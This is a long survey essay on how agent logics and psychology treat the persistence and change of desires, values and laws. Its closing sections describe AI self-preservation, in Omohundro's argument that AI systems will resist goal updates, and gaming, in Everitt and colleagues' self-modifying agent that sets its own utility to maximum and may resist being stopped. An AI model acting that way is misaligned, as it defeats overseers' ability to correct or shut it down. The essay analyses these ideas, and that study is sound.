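Here ⟨♯φ⟩ means "after the suggestion that φ", and ⟨pref⟩ψ means that ψ is true at some world at least as good as this one. The axiom restates the rule for removing links, under which a link from this world to another remains if φ is false at this world or true at the other. Repeatedly applying this axiom and a few others translates any statement about the agent's preferences after a suggestion into one about its preferences beforehand, so the logic is complete and decidable.

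But no axiom implies that a suggestion will be made, or that the agent will take it. Rosa might ignore her friend's suggestion and order a steak. Van Benthem considers this a proper division of labour because people respond to commands and claims in many different ways, and the logic should show where the modeller has to supply a trigger. For Rosa, the modeller has to specify the event, the proposition it concerns, whether she accepts it, and which operation she then performs. This information must come from psychology or from a designer's decision.

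These logics assume that desires persist until an operation changes the ranking. Most of them have no operators for past and future, so expressing that Rosa once preferred meat requires adding a record of earlier stages. *A history based logic for dynamic preference updates* (Baskent and McCusker, 2019) does something similar by adding preferences to models built from histories.

The way a logic represents learning can also end a desire unintentionally. In the simplest method, an agent who learns φ discards every world where φ is false. If Ann learns that she has not got the job and discards the worlds where she gets it, she has nothing left to compare her situation with, so she cannot be disappointed. Van Benthem and Liu's alternative keeps those worlds in the ranking, but the agent no longer considers them possible. Ann can then know that she has not got the job and still think it would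 have been better if she had, a combination they call regret.

### Emotions that change the strength of a goal

Emotions can also change desires, as when someone who is refused a job copes by no longer wanting it. Adam and Longin observe that many artificial agents express emotions but that few change their behaviour as a result.

Dastani and Lorini (2012), in *A logic of emotions*, give exact rules for coping by attaching numbers to beliefs and desires. Des_k l means the agent gives the outcome l a desirability of k. The agent wants to achieve l if k is positive, wants to avoid it if k is negative, and doesn't care if k is zero. The intensity of an emotion is a function of the strengths of a belief and a goal, such as their average or product.

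When the agent moves, lifts something or observes something, its desires stay the same:

[α]Des_k l ↔ Des_k l

Here α is any physical action or observation, and the formula means that l has desirability k after α if and only if it had desirability k before. Both persistence axioms for desires therefore hold across all such events. Desires change only when the agent copes, by a fixed amount ω that represents how drastically this agent tends to respond to its emotions. Desirability values are capped in both directions.

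In their example, a robot intends to move a heavy container to a target position. This requires a full battery, but the robot discovers that its battery is only half full. It is now certain that its plan will leave the target position empty, which it wants to avoid, so it is distressed. Half a battery is enough to move a lighter container, so the robot believes that it can still prevent the bad result. If its distress reaches a threshold θ, it may therefore cope by dropping its intention to move the heavy one.

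Suppose instead that the battery is almost flat and the robot can move neither container. Under the rules, it can then engage in wishful thinking, by lowering the strength of its belief that the plan will fail, or in mental disengagement, by raising the desirability of an empty target position. Suppose certainty has a strength of 10, an empty position has a desirability of −6, and intensity is the product of their magnitudes. The distress is then 10 × 6 = 60, above the threshold of 30. If ω is 4, disengagement raises the desirability to −2 and reduces the distress to 20, which is below the threshold, so the robot does nothing further to reduce it.

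If ω is 8, the desirability rises from −6 to 2. The robot now wants the position to be empty and, as long as it still intends to carry out its plan, it satisfies the definition of joy about the plan's failure, with an intensity of 20. It goes further than the fox in the fable, who only decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The rules also treat "the position is empty" and "there is a container at the position" as unrelated outcomes, so coping changes the desirability of one without changing the other. A robot that wanted a container there with strength 6 would still want it, and would also want the position empty. A designer could prevent this by requiring the two desirabilities to be opposites, and could prevent the unwanted joy by not letting coping raise a negative desirability above zero.

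Another limitation is that the conditions for coping determine only when a response is possible, not whether the robot will deceive itself or stop caring, and Dastani and Lorini discuss only responses to negative emotions. The logic is therefore an incomplete account of why desires change. But it identifies a particular cause and keeps desires stable when that cause is absent, which is what a designer needs to relax the original axioms for conversations about bad news.

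### Laws that hold until somebody ends them

Changing what people ought to do is different from changing what they want. An officer who orders a soldier to clean his boots gives him an obligation, whether or not he comes to want clean boots. In *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences*, Yamada (2008) treats these as separate effects. He combines van Benthem and Liu's preference upgrade with his own logic of commands, so that an order can change the soldier's obligations without changing his preferences. A model of ideals needs the same separation, with one operation for enacting a rule and another for adopting it as one's own.

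Enacted rules are well suited to the pattern that the situation calculus uses for goals. If a law is in force on one day, it is in force on the next unless somebody has ended it:

InForce(n, t + 1) ↔ Enact(n, t) ∨ (InForce(n, t) ∧ ¬End(n, t))

This works as long as ending a law affects only the future. Suppose a town bans parking on Mill Street from 1 March, and Carl parks there on 10 March. If the council repeals the ban on 1 April, people may park there from then on, but Carl still broke the law in March. If a court instead annuls the ban on 1 April because the council had no power to impose it, the ban counts as never having existed, so Carl did nothing illegal.

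A logic with a single timeline can't represent the annulment properly, because each moment in a history either has the ban or does not. On 20 March it was correct to say that Carl had broken the law on 10 March, but on 2 April it is correct to say that he had not. Around 2010, Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo first tried to model changes in the law with techniques for revising beliefs, and concluded that these did not work. Their solution uses two timelines, one for the days to which the law applies and one for successive versions of the law.

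The idea can be written as Idl(φ, t, v), meaning "according to the law as it stands on day v, φ is required on day t". Let φ be "nobody parks on Mill Street". On any day v in March, Idl(φ, t, v) is true for every day t from 1 March onwards. What happens on 1 April changes the later versions:

- After a repeal, Idl(φ, t, v) is true for the days t in March and false for all other days.
- After an annulment, Idl(φ, t, v) is false for every day t.

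The old versions stay on record in both cases, so one can still explain why the warden fined Carl.

The persistence of ideals now consists of two assumptions. The first is that, within a single version of the law, a rule that applies on one day also applies on the next. The second is that the law stays the same from one version to the next. Under repeal, the first assumption fails on the day the ban ends. The second fails under both repeal and annulment. A modeller who writes only one persistence axiom can easily miss that the two assumptions can fail separately.

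Once the ban is deleted, the logic still needs a rule for what happens to its consequences. Carl paid the fine because of the ban and a separate rule about penalties. After an annulment, a legal system might refund all the fines, or only those that people had appealed against. An annulment also doesn't change what people believed at the time. Carl thought he was breaking a valid law, so under the 2009 definition of shame, which depends on the agent's standards before the action, he can remain ashamed after he learns that the ban was never valid.

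### Changed ideals and corrected beliefs

A woman who ate meat without qualms until she was forty now thinks eating it is wrong. Her change of view could resemble a repeal, where her ideal is different only from now on, or an annulment, where she believes eating meat was wrong all along.

Neither comparison is needed if her view changed because she learnt new facts. If she has always thought it wrong to cause needless pain, and has just learnt how farmers treat pigs, her basic moral view has not changed. Her view about meat was derived, as Ann's desire for the job was, so the modeller only has to revise her beliefs about farming. The case is harder if she knew all the facts and did not think animals' pain mattered.

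On the first reading, she has corrected a belief about a fixed ideal. The modeller can keep the persistence axioms for Idl and revise only Bel_i Idl φ, where φ means that she does not eat meat. The 2009 logic already imposes this reading, and if the modeller amends its definition of shame, the woman may be ashamed of her earlier meals. She can also be uncertain about the ideal, as she might be about any other fact. If she expects a year of careful thought to convince her that eating eggs is wrong too, she has some reason to think it is wrong already. That reason would be much weaker if she expected pressure from her friends to change her mind.

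Like the tourist in Sweden, the woman changes her mind about which histories are possible, so the modeller does not have to know the fixed ideals. If she was certain that eating meat was acceptable, she needs a belief revision method that can bring back histories she had ruled out.

Suppose instead that the ideal itself has changed. The modeller must drop the persistence axioms, give the woman her own set of ideal worlds, and specify an operation that changes this set, such as a radical revision with "no meat". Her earlier meals did not violate the ideals she had at the time, so she has no reason to be ashamed. Expecting to reject eggs next year gives her no reason to avoid them now, just as a Swede in 1966 had no reason to start driving on the right. It is also harder to say that her views have improved, because the old and new ideals are simply different and calling one better requires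 a further standard. On the first reading, her views have improved if they have become true.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are fixed moral truths, and no choice of axioms will settle that question. But a modeller can choose different axioms for different kinds of ideal. The act that abolished slavery in most of the British Empire took effect on 1 August 1834. Most people would say that the law changed on that day and that slavery had been just as wrong the day before. Expressing both claims requires separate operators for law and morality, with persistence axioms only for morality. The 2009 logic has a single operator for laws, moral rules and habits, so it can make the wrongness of slavery permanent only by making its illegality permanent too.

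## Checking how long desires and values last

Adam and colleagues defend their axioms as realistic for short intervals, and they use the same axioms for desires and ideals. Psychologists have data relevant to both choices. They have asked people how long their cravings last, offered them the same snacks twice, and repeated questions about values and moral dilemmas after intervals from a week to many years. None of these studies was designed to test a persistence axiom, so a modeller has to check which attitude each one measured and over what interval.

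### Passing desires

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a pocket device to carry for a week. It sounded seven times a day at random moments. Each time, participants reported any desire they felt or had felt in the past half hour, what it was for and how long they had felt it. The reports covered 7,827 desires, most often to eat (28 per cent), sleep (10 per cent) or drink (9 per cent). The median duration was 16 to 20 minutes.

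This figure is only a rough guide to how long a desire lasts. If somebody was still hungry when the device sounded, her hunger lasted longer than she reported. But a random signal is more likely to catch a craving that lasts two hours than one that lasts two minutes, which makes the typical desire look longer than it is. Also, most participants were students, with an average age of 25.

Hofmann and colleagues count something as a desire only while its object is "in focal attention", so their result concerns occurrent desires and does not refute a persistence axiom for dispositional ones. But it does count against applying the axiom to a wish for dinner or for sunshine on a walk, since either could end during a half-hour conversation. Participants acted on 48 per cent of their desires, so for many desires a modeller would do better to specify an exit condition, such as having eaten, than a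 number of minutes.

A desire about next week has more time to change. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose a snack to receive a week later, either a healthy one (apples and bananas) or an unhealthy one (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). When the researchers came back, they said they had no record of the first choice and let everyone choose again. They varied hunger by making each visit either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, with 50 people in each of the four combinations of visit times.

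| Hungry at the first choice? | Hungry a week later? | Chose fruit in advance | Fruit-choosers who switched to an unhealthy snack | Others who switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22% | 82% | 5% |
| No | Yes | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Yes | No | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| No | No | 74% | 62% | 8% |

Across the four groups, about half of the employees chose fruit in advance. Roughly 70 of them switched to an unhealthy snack on the day, while about five people switched the other way. Random inconsistency can't explain this, because it would have produced similar numbers of switches in both directions. A change in hunger wasn't necessary either, since people in the last row had just had lunch on both occasions, and most of those who had chosen fruit still changed their minds.

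Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people give extra weight to whatever they will get immediately. In their numerical example, the healthy option yields 25 units of satisfaction at first and 200 later, while the unhealthy one yields 100 at first and 100 later. The person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value:

- Choosing on the day: healthy 25 + 100 = 125, unhealthy 100 + 50 = 150.
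- Choosing in advance: healthy 12.5 + 100 = 112.5, unhealthy 50 + 50 = 100.

She prefers the healthy option in advance and the unhealthy one on the day, although she has learnt nothing new and the four basic values are the same. Keeping an agent's basic desires fixed and revising its beliefs was enough to explain why Ann stopped wanting the job, but to reproduce this reversal the modeller also has to include how far in the future the outcome is.

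Hunger at the time of choosing also affected what people chose for the following week. Among people who would receive the snack just after eating, 74 per cent chose fruit if they had also just eaten when they chose, but only 56 per cent did if they were hungry. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes an experiment with people who had fasted for ten hours and reports that hunger can also affect decisions unrelated to food.

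The snack experiment may exaggerate how readily people change their minds, because the researchers reminded anyone who felt bound by the first choice that they could have any snack. The first choice still helped predict the second, since about 30 per cent of those who had chosen fruit took it on the day, compared with 5 per cent of the others. A modeller could use a preference about next week's food as evidence of what somebody will want, but should not treat it as fixed for the week.

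### What a correlation between two dates shows

Studies of values often report the correlation between the scores of the same people on two dates. This number is easy to misread as a measure of how little people have changed. Suppose that three people rate the importance of tradition from 1 to 9, and that one of two things happens over the next ten years:

| | Pia | Omar | Ruth | Average | Correlation with the first date |
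|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First date | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | |
| Ten years later, if all three become more traditional | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Ten years later, if Pia and Ruth change places | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −1 |

If all three become more traditional and keep their rank order, the correlation is perfect even though all of them have changed. If Pia and Ruth change places, the average stays the same even though two of the three have changed a great deal. The persistence axioms apply to each person separately, so neither a high correlation nor a constant average is enough to support them.

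A logic also has no ratings, so the modeller must choose a cut-off above which something counts as desirable. If the cut-off is 5 and all three ratings rise by two points, only Omar acquires a new desire.

Random error in people's answers has the opposite effect and makes stable attitudes look changeable. A person may tick 4 one week and 5 the next because she read the question carelessly. If such errors on the two dates are unrelated, and the test is equally reliable on both, then

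observed correlation = reliability × true correlation

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. An observed correlation of 0.66 would imply a true correlation of about 0.83 if the reliability were 0.8. If the reliability were itself 0.66, the true correlation would be 1, and the whole shortfall would be error.

### Basic values

Most recent research on values uses questionnaires based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes ten basic values, including security, tradition, hedonism and benevolence. In agent logic terms, these values fall somewhere between dispositional desires and internalised ideals.

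Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed 270 young adults for eight years, a period in which many people finish their education, start work and marry. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* reports that the team examined four aspects of change and still found "substantial stability". This is fairly good evidence for treating a young adult's basic values as approximately fixed for a few years. It does not justify treating the desires derived from those values as fixed, because someone can value security throughout her twenties and want a different job every year.

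Longer studies find more change. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed German data on 1,209 highly educated peace activists followed from 1999 to 2017 and on a representative sample of the population interviewed between 1990 and 2016. Values continued to develop in adulthood, though more slowly than earlier in life. The representative sample also supported this conclusion, which matters because peace activists are an unusual group in which to study values.

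Few other studies cover such long periods. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, most of the evidence from following the same adults covers three months to three years. Taciano Milfont's study of New Zealanders is at the upper end of this range, so it can't show whether values last for decades. Comparing people of different ages at a single date can't show this either. Older people tend to care more about conservation values such as tradition and security, but this could be because they have aged or because they grew up in a different time. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* summarises Schwartz's list of likely causes of value change in adults, which includes upheavals such as war or economic crisis, physical decline, and events such as becoming a parent or retiring. A modeller could use these causes as exit conditions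 for values.

Even over short periods, a stable average can conceal changes in individuals. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, asked 155 American college students to rate Schwartz's ten values twice, a year apart. Another 203 students rated them twice, four months apart, and graduated in between. The average rating hardly changed, because about as many people gave the values more importance overall as gave them less. Some of the individual change must be measurement error, since the questionnaire had only one question for each value.

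### Moral judgements

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) tested whether people judge the same moral dilemmas consistently about a week apart. The study gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which somebody could save five lives by causing one death. Participants rated each action from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), then rated it again six to eight days later, after the researchers had changed the characters' names. The correlation between the ratings in the two sessions was 0.66. On average, 49 per cent of the ratings for a dilemma changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, switching from right to wrong or the reverse. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six judgements.

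After another six to eight days, 241 of them rated the dilemmas for a third time. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with those from the second session, and 12 per cent of the judgements reversed. People seldom seemed to have a reason for changing their minds. Only 16 per cent said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their view of at least one, and these people made less than a fifth of the changes. The changes generally did not last. Someone who had changed a rating between the first two sessions had about three times the odds of changing it again.

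People might have reversed their answers because they answered carelessly despite having a settled judgement, or because their judgement changed. Many might also have had no settled view and made one up each time. In that case, neither Bel_i Idl φ nor Bel_i Idl ¬φ would be true on either day in the 2009 logic, so their attitudes would have persisted even though their answers varied. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong could not rule out measurement error, but they point out that even if such error explains the reversals, a researcher who classified people by a single dilemma would classify about one in seven differently a week later.

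Such dilemmas are deliberately hard, but people do not seem clearly more consistent about general moral principles. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong list earlier retests of a questionnaire about such principles, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. An agent that has heard a user's verdict on a hard case should therefore assume that she will probably, but not certainly, hold the same view next week. Within one conversation, the agent can reasonably assume that the verdict stays the same, though no study here tested an interval that short.

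This evidence concerns internalised ideals. Whether a law is still in force depends on the statute book, not on people's answers to a questionnaire. The evidence gives little reason to use one persistence rule for all desires and another for all ideals, because each category is too varied. A craving can last for minutes and a standing value for years, while a law can remain in force long after citizens have changed their minds about it.

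### People's forecasts of their own change

The persistence axioms make every agent certain that she will keep her present desires. Real people expect some change, though possibly too little. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the ten Schwartz values. They then asked some participants to answer as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years. This let them compare, for example, the forecasts of thirty-year-olds with the memories of forty-year-olds, since both covered the same decade of life. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap was smaller among older people but did not disappear.

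The researchers found a similar gap when they asked 7,130 people about their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and the name of their best friend. In an experiment with 170 people, one group said they would pay an average of $129 today to see their current favourite band in ten years, while another group would pay only $80 to see a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

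The gap could have arisen because people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality, using data from 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. They used a measure of agreement that, unlike an ordinary correlation, also falls when everybody's score shifts in the same direction. Agreement was 0.52 between the two tests, 0.51 between people's present and remembered personalities, and 0.65 between their present and predicted ones. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little.

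Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the two groups had taken different personality tests, and that nobody checked the forecasts about values or preferences against what happened. He also thinks the concert comparison is unfair, because people know what their old favourite band has done in the past ten years and may have seen it many times.

The science writer David Berreby reports a further objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose that a woman thinks each of her five favourites has a 40 per cent chance of changing. "The same" is the best prediction for each one, so she predicts no changes, although she expects two on average (5 × 0.4). She isn't biased, but the study would count her as underestimating change. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change,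 "as a person". These people also predicted less change than they remembered. This is better evidence of a bias, but it concerns people's general impression of themselves and not any particular desire.

Molouki and colleagues followed the same students over time, so they could compare forecasts with later answers. On average, the students' forecasts underestimated the change in their scores by 0.72 standard deviations, and their later recollections underestimated it by 0.51. Most of the forecasting error came from students whose scores fell, since they had generally expected to improve. But random error could also contribute to the gap, because it makes later answers differ from earlier ones even if nobody has changed, while each student made her forecast in the same sitting as she described herself. The pattern appeared for a five-item personality test with a two-week retest correlation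 of 0.80, but not for a ten-item test with a correlation of 0.92. This suggests that random error accounts for at least some of the apparent underestimation.

The illusion may also depend on what people are forecasting. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) used three waves of data from 2,390 Americans and found that most of them either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) disputed this conclusion. Busseri and Harris (2020) replied that the two sides disagree because one measures the direction of change and the other only its size. Someone who expects to gain a point but loses one has predicted the size of the change perfectly but got its direction wrong. The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi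 Omura also found that the illusion's strength differed between Japanese and American participants.

In the most recent large study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared their answers with data on 166,971 people in four countries. The respondents thought that personality traits changed less than nearly all the other characteristics. The data showed that average changes in personality were similar to changes in things like income and life satisfaction, and often greater. These averages do not show how many individuals changed, and they do not measure desires or values.

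For an agent logic, the difference between looking forward and looking back matters more than the exact size of the bias. People readily report that they have changed but have trouble predicting that they will change again. To model beliefs about desires realistically, a designer therefore needs different rules for the past and the future. An artificial agent also should not treat a user's confidence that she will still want something in ten years as strong evidence that she will.

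### Assigned goals in language-model agents

Researchers have begun to test whether agents built on language models keep to a goal over a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its instructed goal over time. They measured how far agents' choices departed from a neutral baseline when the agents faced competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means. All of the agents drifted more when a long task required them to adapt or when the researchers applied adversarial pressure, but some kept to the goal much better than others. In a follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), newer agents mostly kept their goal under pressure but often began to drift when they took over a task from a weaker agent that had already drifted. *Learning to Steer LLM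 Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the whole task, as when an agent whose job is to check answers accepts only those that are beyond doubt. All three papers study how agents follow an assigned goal, which is different from having a stable desire, because a program could follow its instructions perfectly without wanting anything.

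## Deciding whether changing desires harm the agent

Desires change, sometimes within minutes and often over years. Whether these changes make an agent worse off matters to anyone who can choose how stable an artificial agent's desires will be. One practical argument for stability is that others can exploit an agent whose preferences keep reversing. Another is that an agent will probably get less of what it wants now if it later wants something else.

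### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Vera owns painting A. On Monday she would rather have painting B, and on Tuesday she would rather have A again. On both days she is willing to pay 1 for the painting she prefers. A dealer swaps A for B on Monday and B for A on Tuesday, charging 1 each time. Vera ends up with the painting she had at the start, and she is 2 poorer. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

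1. If an agent's preference between two things keeps reversing, she will pay for a swap each time.
2. After two swaps, she has the same thing as before and less money.
3. Having the same thing and less money is worse for her.
4. Therefore, reversing preferences make her worse off.

This is a variant of the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes devised in 1955 as an argument against preferences that form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with C and a hundred dollars. After three trades at a dollar each, he has C again and 97 dollars. Alex has all three preferences at once, whereas Vera's preference changes each day.

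Premise 3 is doubtful if Vera hangs each painting as soon as she gets it. She has then paid for two days with the picture she liked best, much as if she had rented it. The University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* summarises a related result that the economist Peter Hammond proved in 1976. If a consumer can predict short-term fluctuations in her tastes and prices stay constant, her purchases over a long period match those that would maximise a single, fixed utility function. Someone who wants soup in winter and ice cream in summer can budget for both. Vera gets nothing for her money only if she doesn't enjoy the paintings in between, for example because the dealer delivers on Wednesday.

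In that case, premise 1 fails if she can predict her own preferences. On Monday she knows that if she buys B, she will pay to swap back on Tuesday and end up with A and 2 less. If she refuses, she will keep A and her money. She wants B, but neither choice will leave her with it, so she refuses.

Foresight does not protect everybody. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a pump that works on an agent with cyclical preferences who sees it coming, provided that the exploiter is persistent. Suppose that a dealer visits Alex on three days and always offers him the computer he prefers to the one he has, whether or not he accepted the previous offer. Alex can reason backwards from the last day:

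- On day three, he will accept, whichever computer he has.
- On day two, he knows that he will trade tomorrow. If he still has C, accepting today will get him A for two dollars in total, and refusing will get him B for one. He prefers A to B, so he will accept. The same reasoning applies if he has A or B.
- On day one, he knows that he will trade on both remaining days. Accepting will bring him back to C for three dollars, and refusing will get him A for two. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.

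The same persistence does not work on Vera. If the dealer returns every day for a fortnight and delivers at the end, she will get whichever painting she prefers on the last day, whatever she does before then. She therefore has no reason to pay more than once. The dealer can exploit her only if she doesn't know that her preferences will reverse.

The argument also assumes that Vera wants to keep her money on both days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that she has no lasting concerns. If Vera were like this, it would be hard to say how the dealer has harmed her. The argument can therefore show at most that some unforeseen changes of desire are bad for desires that last. Rabinowicz doubts that being open to exploitation proves a preference irrational, even when foresight would not protect the agent.

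Stable preferences don't prevent this kind of trouble either. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Once a week he can turn the current up by one of a thousand steps, each too small to feel, and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it down again. He always prefers one more step, and although his preferences never change, he is eventually in such pain that he would rather have stayed at zero without the money.

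### Four ways of choosing

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a consumer who makes the best possible spending plan will follow it later if everything turns out as he expected. He found that in general the consumer will do so only if he discounts the future at a constant rate, giving a benefit t days away the weight k^t for some fixed k.

Suppose an agent can have 100 on day 10 or 120 on day 11. With k = 0.9, the later benefit is always worth 120 × 0.9 = 108 for every 100 of the earlier one, so waiting is better both in advance and on day 10. A consumer who halves the value of anything that is not immediate, like the person in Read and van Leeuwen's snack example, plans to wait because the later benefit is worth 60 and the earlier one 50. On day 10, however, the earlier benefit is immediate and worth the full 100, so the consumer takes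 it. Shefrin (2025) notes that economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean this kind of reversal, in which people appear to change their minds over time, for example by putting off until tomorrow what they put off yesterday.

Strotz begins his article with a line from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks to be tied up. The story makes a simple decision tree. In harbour, Odysseus can take a longer route or sail past the Sirens. If he sails past them, he will hear their song and then either sail on or land on their island. He can also have the crew tie him to the mast, which removes the second choice. Suppose that he values the outcomes like this:

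| Outcome | Value to him in harbour | Value to him during the song |
|---|---|---|
| He takes the longer route | 6 | Does not arise |
| He hears the song untied and sails on | 10 | 4 |
| He hears the song untied and lands | 0 | 12 |
| He hears the song tied to the mast | 9 | 3 |

A naive Odysseus assumes that he will go on wanting what he wants in harbour. He stays untied, expecting to sail past and get 10, but then lands, which was worth 0 to him when he set out. Strotz calls a consumer who behaves like this a spendthrift.

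If he is sophisticated, he predicts that he would land. With no rope on board, his real choice is between 0 and 6, so he takes the longer route. Strotz calls this consistent planning, which means choosing the best of the plans one will actually carry out. If there is a rope, he can precommit by having the crew use it, and get 9.

A resolute Odysseus sails past untied after deciding to sail on, and then does what he decided. He gets 10.

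An agent that reasons in the logic of Adam and colleagues is certain that its desires will last. If its desires can in fact change, it will choose like the naive Odysseus, because the persistence axioms prevent it from taking precautions. Writing these axioms into an agent's reasoning therefore protects it only if its desires are fixed.

Naive and sophisticated choices may both fail to fit any single ranking of the outcomes, as Hammond pointed out in another 1976 article, *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*. Without the rope, Odysseus has three options: sailing past the Sirens, landing, or taking the longer route. The sophisticated Odysseus would sail past if landing were impossible, but he takes the longer route when landing is possible, even though he does not want to land when he is in harbour. The naive Odysseus lands when all three outcomes are possible, but he would take the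 longer route if landing were the only alternative. Hammond proved that, under special assumptions, both kinds of choice are coherent exactly when they coincide. Tastes can change without causing this problem. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines consumers whose tastes change but who have no reason to revise their plans, and finds that having no reason to revise them makes these consumers less vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

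Sophisticated choice also requires the agent to predict its choice at every later point, which is impossible in a large decision tree. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026), which also uses Odysseus and the Sirens as its main example, models an agent that stops looking ahead at some point and assigns a subjective evaluation to the position there, as chess programs do. If the agent's desires may change after that point, its evaluation has to include a guess about what it will want.

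### The price of binding oneself

Strotz gives everyday examples of precommitment, such as savings clubs with low rates of return. He also chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He thinks people do not bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. Suppose there is one chance in five that the ship will get into difficulties and the crew will need Odysseus, and that he values being tied up in that case at −10. The rope is then worth

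0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (−10) = 5.2

which is less than the 6 he gets by taking the longer route.

The philosopher Edward McClennen recommended resolute choice in 1990, partly because a resolute agent can stay safe with less hardship. Odysseus, for example, avoids both the discomfort of the rope and the delay of the longer route. But once he hears the song, landing is worth 12 to him and sailing on only 4, and having made a plan in harbour does not change either number. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice seems compelling from a different perspective than the one from which it could guide action. Rabinowicz also denies that rationality requires resoluteness, because he thinks rationality applies to each action separately and not to a whole series.

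If a resolute person comes to prefer sailing on because he decided to, his preference does not reverse, and he doesn't need a special way of choosing. Resoluteness is also a bad policy when the new preference rests on better information. If Odysseus discovered while passing that the singers were shipwrecked sailors calling for help, he should land. A resolute agent therefore needs some rule for distinguishing temptation from new evidence, much as a committed agent needs conditions for dropping an intention.

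All of these comparisons use Odysseus's values in harbour. By his values during the song, landing is the best outcome, so the naive policy works perfectly. Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers who take turns dividing the income from an estate. The eldest decides each year, and everyone knows he will be the next to die. Asking which division is best for the family raises the usual problems of weighing different people's interests, and Strotz thinks weighing one person's interests at different dates raises the same problems.

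As a partial solution, he suggests letting people bind themselves only in matters that are still some years away. In 1955, Mr Smith can judge as well as anybody how to divide his money between 1960 and 1970, because neither date is close enough to tempt him. This is sensible for temptation, but less so for lasting changes in Mr Smith's values, since in 1955 he may be a poor judge of what will matter to him in 1970.

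### Why an agent might protect its goals

The second argument for stability applies even without a dealer or a temptation. Suppose a gardening robot aims to grow trees, and somebody offers it an update that would make it prefer lawns. If it refuses, it will produce a garden worth 10 by its present goal. If it accepts, it will produce a lawn with a few trees, worth 3 by its present goal and 12 by its new one.

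In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will try to protect their goals in situations like this. The argument goes as follows:

1. The robot chooses the action that it expects to serve its present goal best.
2. Its present goal will do better if its future self has the same goal.
3. The robot can influence which goal its future self has.
4. Therefore, other things being equal, it will act to keep its present goal.

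Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. Wanting trees and being able to predict its own behaviour are enough to give the robot this drive, without a separate desire to stay the same.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into theorems and found that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. They distinguish three kinds of agent, which would evaluate the update like this:

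| Agent | Utility function it uses for the future | How it expects to behave after the update | Value of refusing | Value of accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | It will make a lawn | 10 | 12 |
| Ignorant | The present one | It will go on growing trees | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | The present one | It will make a lawn | 10 | 3 |

The hedonistic robot accepts the update. If it could write updates for itself, it would do something more drastic. In the mathematical model, an outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and the agent multiplies the utility of a step n steps away by γ^n, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The highest total it could possibly get is

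1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is 10 if γ is 0.9. A hedonistic agent can guarantee itself this total by adopting a utility function that equals 1 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that plays chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it set its own utility function to 1, and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility function, and might be difficult to stop.

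The ignorant robot is indifferent to the update, because it does not realise that the update will affect what it does. It might accept by accident and grow very few trees.

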